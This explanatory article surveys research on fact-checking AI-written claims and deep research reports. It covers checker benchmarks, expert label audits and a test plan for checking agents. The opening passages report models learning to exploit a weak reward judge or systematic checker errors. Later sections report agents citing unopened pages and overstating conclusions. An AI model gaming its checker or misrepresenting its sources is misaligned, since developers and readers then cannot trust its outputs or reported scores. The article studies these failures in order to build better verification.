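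These random errors change every time the model sees a problem, so it can't learn to cause them, whereas a real checker makes the same mistake repeatedly. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 70.4. In the run with the smaller judge, the judge's rewards kept rising while the programs got worse. The model seems to have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, although the experiment wasn't designed to identify the cause.

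*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic checker errors, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid, can slow training, halt its progress or ruin the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Wrongly accepting bad answers is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting good ones, because the model can learn to produce more of whatever the checker accepts. Of the 46 training studies, 44 used Qwen models, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics, so the findings may not carry over fully to factual claims.

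Fact-checkers do make such errors, for example by matching the year in a claim but not the event. A model trained against such a checker could learn to write claims that share names and dates with easily found pages, even if the pages don't support them. The audit by Amatya and colleagues largely confirmed VeriScore's acceptances, but a checker's accuracy can fall as training changes the model. So a developer should have people regularly check a sample of the claims that the checker accepts during training. If the reward keeps rising while these people agree with the checker less often, the model is probably learning to exploit the checker's mistakes.

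## Checking long research reports and testing the checker

Many search agents now write long reports on technical subjects, a product that companies call deep research. These reports are much harder to check than a short factual answer. A single page may be enough to confirm the year a bridge opened, but one sentence in a research report may combine results from several scientific papers and support a conclusion many paragraphs later. The sentence may also cite a real page that doesn't support it. Other sentences have no citation, often because the agent drew them from several sources, and they need checking too.

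### When the citation doesn't support the sentence

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes different errors in two reports. One report claimed that the British competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. The other correctly described a $35 billion takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. A checker therefore needs to judge separately whether the cited page supports the sentence and whether the sentence is true.

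*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well citations supported the claims in reports by 14 models. Software opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations passed the factual check.

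When the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures depend on how the software matches sentences to citations. It applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so some failures may involve sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover.

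Agents also cite pages they haven't opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined 65 reports by each of two models. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from the short extracts in its search results, which often leave out a study's limits and exceptions.

### Conclusions that go beyond their sources

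A conclusion can be wrong even if each part of it has support. One report concluded that three techniques, used together, would let a very large AI model run without slowing down. Its sources showed that each technique can cut costs in some settings, but none had tested all three together. Singha Roy and colleagues call this kind of overstatement "smoothing". They had a language model compare each report's main conclusions with evidence for and against them in the cited documents. The model found material overstatement in 23% to 93% of conclusions, depending on the system and the set of questions. These rates are rough, since a human reader agreed with only 62% of the model's flags.

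The agents overstated less when they had the full text of their sources and were told to match their conclusions to the strength of the evidence. Together, these changes cut the share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

A checker can handle such conclusions by recording which claims they rest on. *VeriGraph* (2026) does this for reports on data analysis, linking each claim to the calculations or earlier claims behind it. A reviewer can then check each premise and, separately, whether the premises together support the claim. The links also show which claims to recheck after a correction.

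### An agent that checks uncited statements too

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, built an agent that checks statements whether or not they have a citation. It divides a report into segments and extracts statements about things such as numbers, dates, events and people. For each statement, it searches the web and gives a verdict of "right", "wrong" or "unknown". The judging model, GPT-5-mini, also receives the surrounding segment and the original research task. For example, the segment can show which company and year "Sales rose 8% that year" refers to.

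The team checked 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems, collected in the second half of 2025. The agent labelled 70% of about 50,000 statements right, 8% wrong and 21% unknown. The table shows averages per report for five of the systems.

| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6 |
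| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4 |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2 |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9 |

Gemini and DeepSeek had almost the same share of correct statements, but Gemini's reports contained over three times as many correct statements and more than twice as many errors. Readers might prefer Gemini for its detail or DeepSeek for its fewer errors. Statements rated "unknown" also lower a system's share, although many of them may be true.

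To test the agent, four experts labelled 80 statements. The agent agreed with them on 73%, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as the same verdict. A human expert then reviewed 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and found the agent right in 14.

This review covered only the cases where the agent and the experts disagreed, as did the review of SAFE against human raters. Every disagreement initially counts against the agent, so reviewing only these cases can raise its score but never lower it. If the agent and the experts made the same mistake, nobody looked at it again. Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* singles it out in its discussion of inappropriate methods. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops the remedy of also reviewing a random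 sample of the agreements.

### How often specialists are wrong

These comparisons assume that the experts are usually right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with PhD students from fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author, and three deep research systems wrote reports on the questions. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

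They judged about 40 claims per report, mostly those central to the report's argument or flagged as doubtful by an automatic checker. Each claim was a full sentence, and it counted as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported.

The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test. They had confirmed that 23 were true and had inserted an error into each of the other 120. In one claim, for example, they changed the estimated share of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another, they swapped the names of two studies, and in a third, they turned one of several factors behind students' listening scores into the main one.

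Without an AI checker, the specialists judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). At least 33 of their 56 mistakes were inserted errors they missed, since only 23 of the hidden claims were true. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%.

Adding more experts may not solve the problem. In a pilot study, people were slower and less accurate on reports even slightly outside their specialty. Second annotators often deferred to the first, so their agreement could make a label look reliable without making it more accurate. Annotators' attention also declined over long sessions, and a single difficult claim could take hours to check.

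### Labels that evidence can change

Huang and colleagues responded by making the labels open to revision. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, starts with the experts' own labels and reasons:

1. A checking agent, called the challenger, judges every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons for the current label and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
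4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

In symbols, Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ ⊕ ΔBₜ, where Bₜ is the current set of labels and reasons, ΔBₜ is the set of accepted changes, and ⊕ means applying them.

The same experts served as auditors. The researchers didn't tell them how good each agent was, but warned them that the agents made mistakes and that the experts' earlier labels contained some too. The first challenger, SmolAgents, is a ReAct-style agent. The next two were versions of the team's checker, DeepFact-Eval.

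| Round | Challenger | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims (%) | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8 | 621 | 65.5 |
| 1 | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 80.4 | 361 | 21.1 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 247 | 7.7 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 90.9 | 182 | 5.7 |

In the first round, the expert was initially wrong and the agent was right on 40 hidden claims. After seeing the agent's evidence, the expert switched to the right answer on 32 of them. On another 23 claims, the expert was initially right and the agent was wrong, and the agent misled the expert on four. Both were wrong on another 16, and the audit corrected none of these.

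The improvement is too large to be chance, but some of it may have come from the experts taking a second look at their labels. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the agents' evidence.

### How DeepFact-Eval compares with earlier checkers

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand a claim, then plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It also checks each document again with specific questions, because a summary may omit the detail that decides the verdict. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more. A cheaper version checks five or ten related claims together.

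The researchers ran the checkers on the 621 test claims with GPT-4.1. They reported costs only for the deep research agents because the older systems' costs were negligible by comparison.

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | Not given |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0 | Not given |
| SAFE | 55.9 | Not given |
| FIRE | 58.5 | Not given |
| SmolAgents | 68.8 | $0.62 |
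| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 76.3 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | 77.9 | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4 | $1.16 |

About 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would be right about 59% of the time. The four older checkers did no better than that. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted 99% of them, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. DeepFact-Eval accepted 88% of the supported claims, and 14% of all the claims it accepted were unsupported.

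The comparison puts the older systems at a disadvantage because they were designed for small, separate claims. The researchers had to combine a system's verdicts on the parts of each sentence into one verdict, and they counted the sentence as rejected if the system rejected any part. For example, a checker that correctly accepts each part 80% of the time would accept a true sentence with four parts only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ = 0.41). A system can therefore do poorly here and still work well on short claims.

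At $1.16 per claim, checking the 87 statements in an average Gemini report would cost about $100. Checking ten related claims at a time would reduce that to about $18. Checking only the claims that matter most would also save money. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two reports and looks up outside sources only for claims that could change which report is better.

### Could the revised labels favour the checker?

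DeepFact-Eval helped revise the labels in two of the three rounds, and the researchers then used those labels to measure its accuracy. This could inflate its score, because experts may accept a persuasive but wrong argument from it, and any mistake it shares with the current label never comes up for review. Of the other checkers in the comparison, only SmolAgents had a chance to challenge the labels.

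Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed that the first problem is real. They had 410 people label the themes in conversations about health and city life, with or without suggestions from a language model. People often took the suggestions, which changed the overall pattern of labels. Language models scored significantly higher when they were evaluated against the assisted labels. Labeling themes requires interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for factual claims that an expert can check against a paper.

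The hidden claims are the best safeguard in DeepFact because their answers don't depend on the challenger. If the audits had mainly persuaded experts to copy the challenger's mistakes, accuracy on these claims should have fallen, but it rose in every round. Huang and colleagues also report that no other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, which supports its top ranking. They don't show how large its lead on the other 478 claims would be with independent labels. The hidden set also has only 23 true claims, so it is a weak test of whether experts learned to reject true statements too readily.

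As another safeguard, the team keeps the reasons and a record of changes for each version of the benchmark, so others can dispute them. An agent may do most of the auditing in future updates, but experts will review the labels again once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. The researchers also tried accepting a revision only if a human and an agent both approved it. This raised accuracy from about 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

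About a month after the audits, the experts labelled claims again and matched their earlier verdicts 92.7% of the time. This shows that they were consistent, but they could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons as they worked, so it doesn't show that they judged the claims independently of the agents. A stronger test would have new experts label a random sample of claims without seeing any checker's output.

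The same concern applies to DeepFact-Eval's results on SciFact. Its accuracy was 84.6%, which the researchers raised to an estimated 94.7% after reviewing the 29 cases where it disagreed with the benchmark. Some labels clearly needed correcting. For example, the benchmark labeled as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, although the evidence behind it ruled out a convincing link only for common variants. But nobody reviewed the 159 agreements in the same way, so 94.7% is probably too high.

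### A test plan for a checking agent

Testing an agent starts with claims whose answers don't come from that agent. A developer can take statements that people have confirmed and insert errors into some of them, as Huang and colleagues did. The set should also include real errors from earlier drafts, because inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

The test set needs true claims as well as false ones, since an agent that rejects everything would catch every error. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems checked 38 of their own claims that a paper closely matched a research question. They rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims but also three of the 12 correct ones. The set should also include claims that the available sources can't settle, such as the one about who designed the Velmere Bridge.

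Here are invented results for 100 claims. "No verdict" means the agent crashed, ran out of steps or returned output the software couldn't read.

| Known answer | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 40 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| False | 40 | 5 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| Sources can't settle it | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 31 | 17 | 4 |

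- **Error detection** is 28/40 = 70%, the share of false claims that the agent refuted.
- **False alarms** are 2/50 = 4%, the share of true claims that it refuted.
- **Abstentions** are 17/100 = 17%. Six were correct, and the other 11 were on claims that the sources could settle.
- **Failures to answer** are 4/100 = 4%, which the developer should report separately because they usually call for a technical repair.

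The agent gave the right verdict on 74 of 100 claims. If the developer counted only "supported" and "refuted" verdicts on claims that the sources can settle, accuracy would be 91% (68 of 75), because this leaves out abstentions, failures and the hardest claims. If an editor also deletes every claim marked "not enough information", this removes 33 of the 40 false claims instead of 28, but also eight of the 50 true ones instead of two.

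The test contains far more errors than most drafts would. Suppose the agent checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. At the same rates, it would refute 70 false claims and 36 true ones, so about a third of its refutations would be wrong. A person should probably review the refutations before anyone changes the text. The rates are also uncertain. The test included only 40 false claims, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

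The developer should also test each stage separately, for example by giving the judge the right passage. In a long report, errors can also arise when agents pass notes to one another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced unsupported and badly cited sentences back through three research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the agent that assembled the text. About 31% of that agent's errors were made-up content, and the rest were citation mistakes. The researchers told the agent not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. As a result, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by five percentage points.

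The developer should run the whole test several times with the same settings and report how much the rates vary, since even identical requests can produce different verdicts. Saving the queries, passages and verdicts from each run helps the developer find out why a result changed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

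The test should also record the time and money spent on every claim, including those where the agent failed. If the invented agent costs $0.30 per claim, the test costs $30, or about $1.07 for each of the 28 errors the agent catches. In the more realistic batch of 1,000 claims, the same agent would cost $300 and catch 70 errors, at about $4.29 each, not counting the time people spend reviewing the 36 false alarms.
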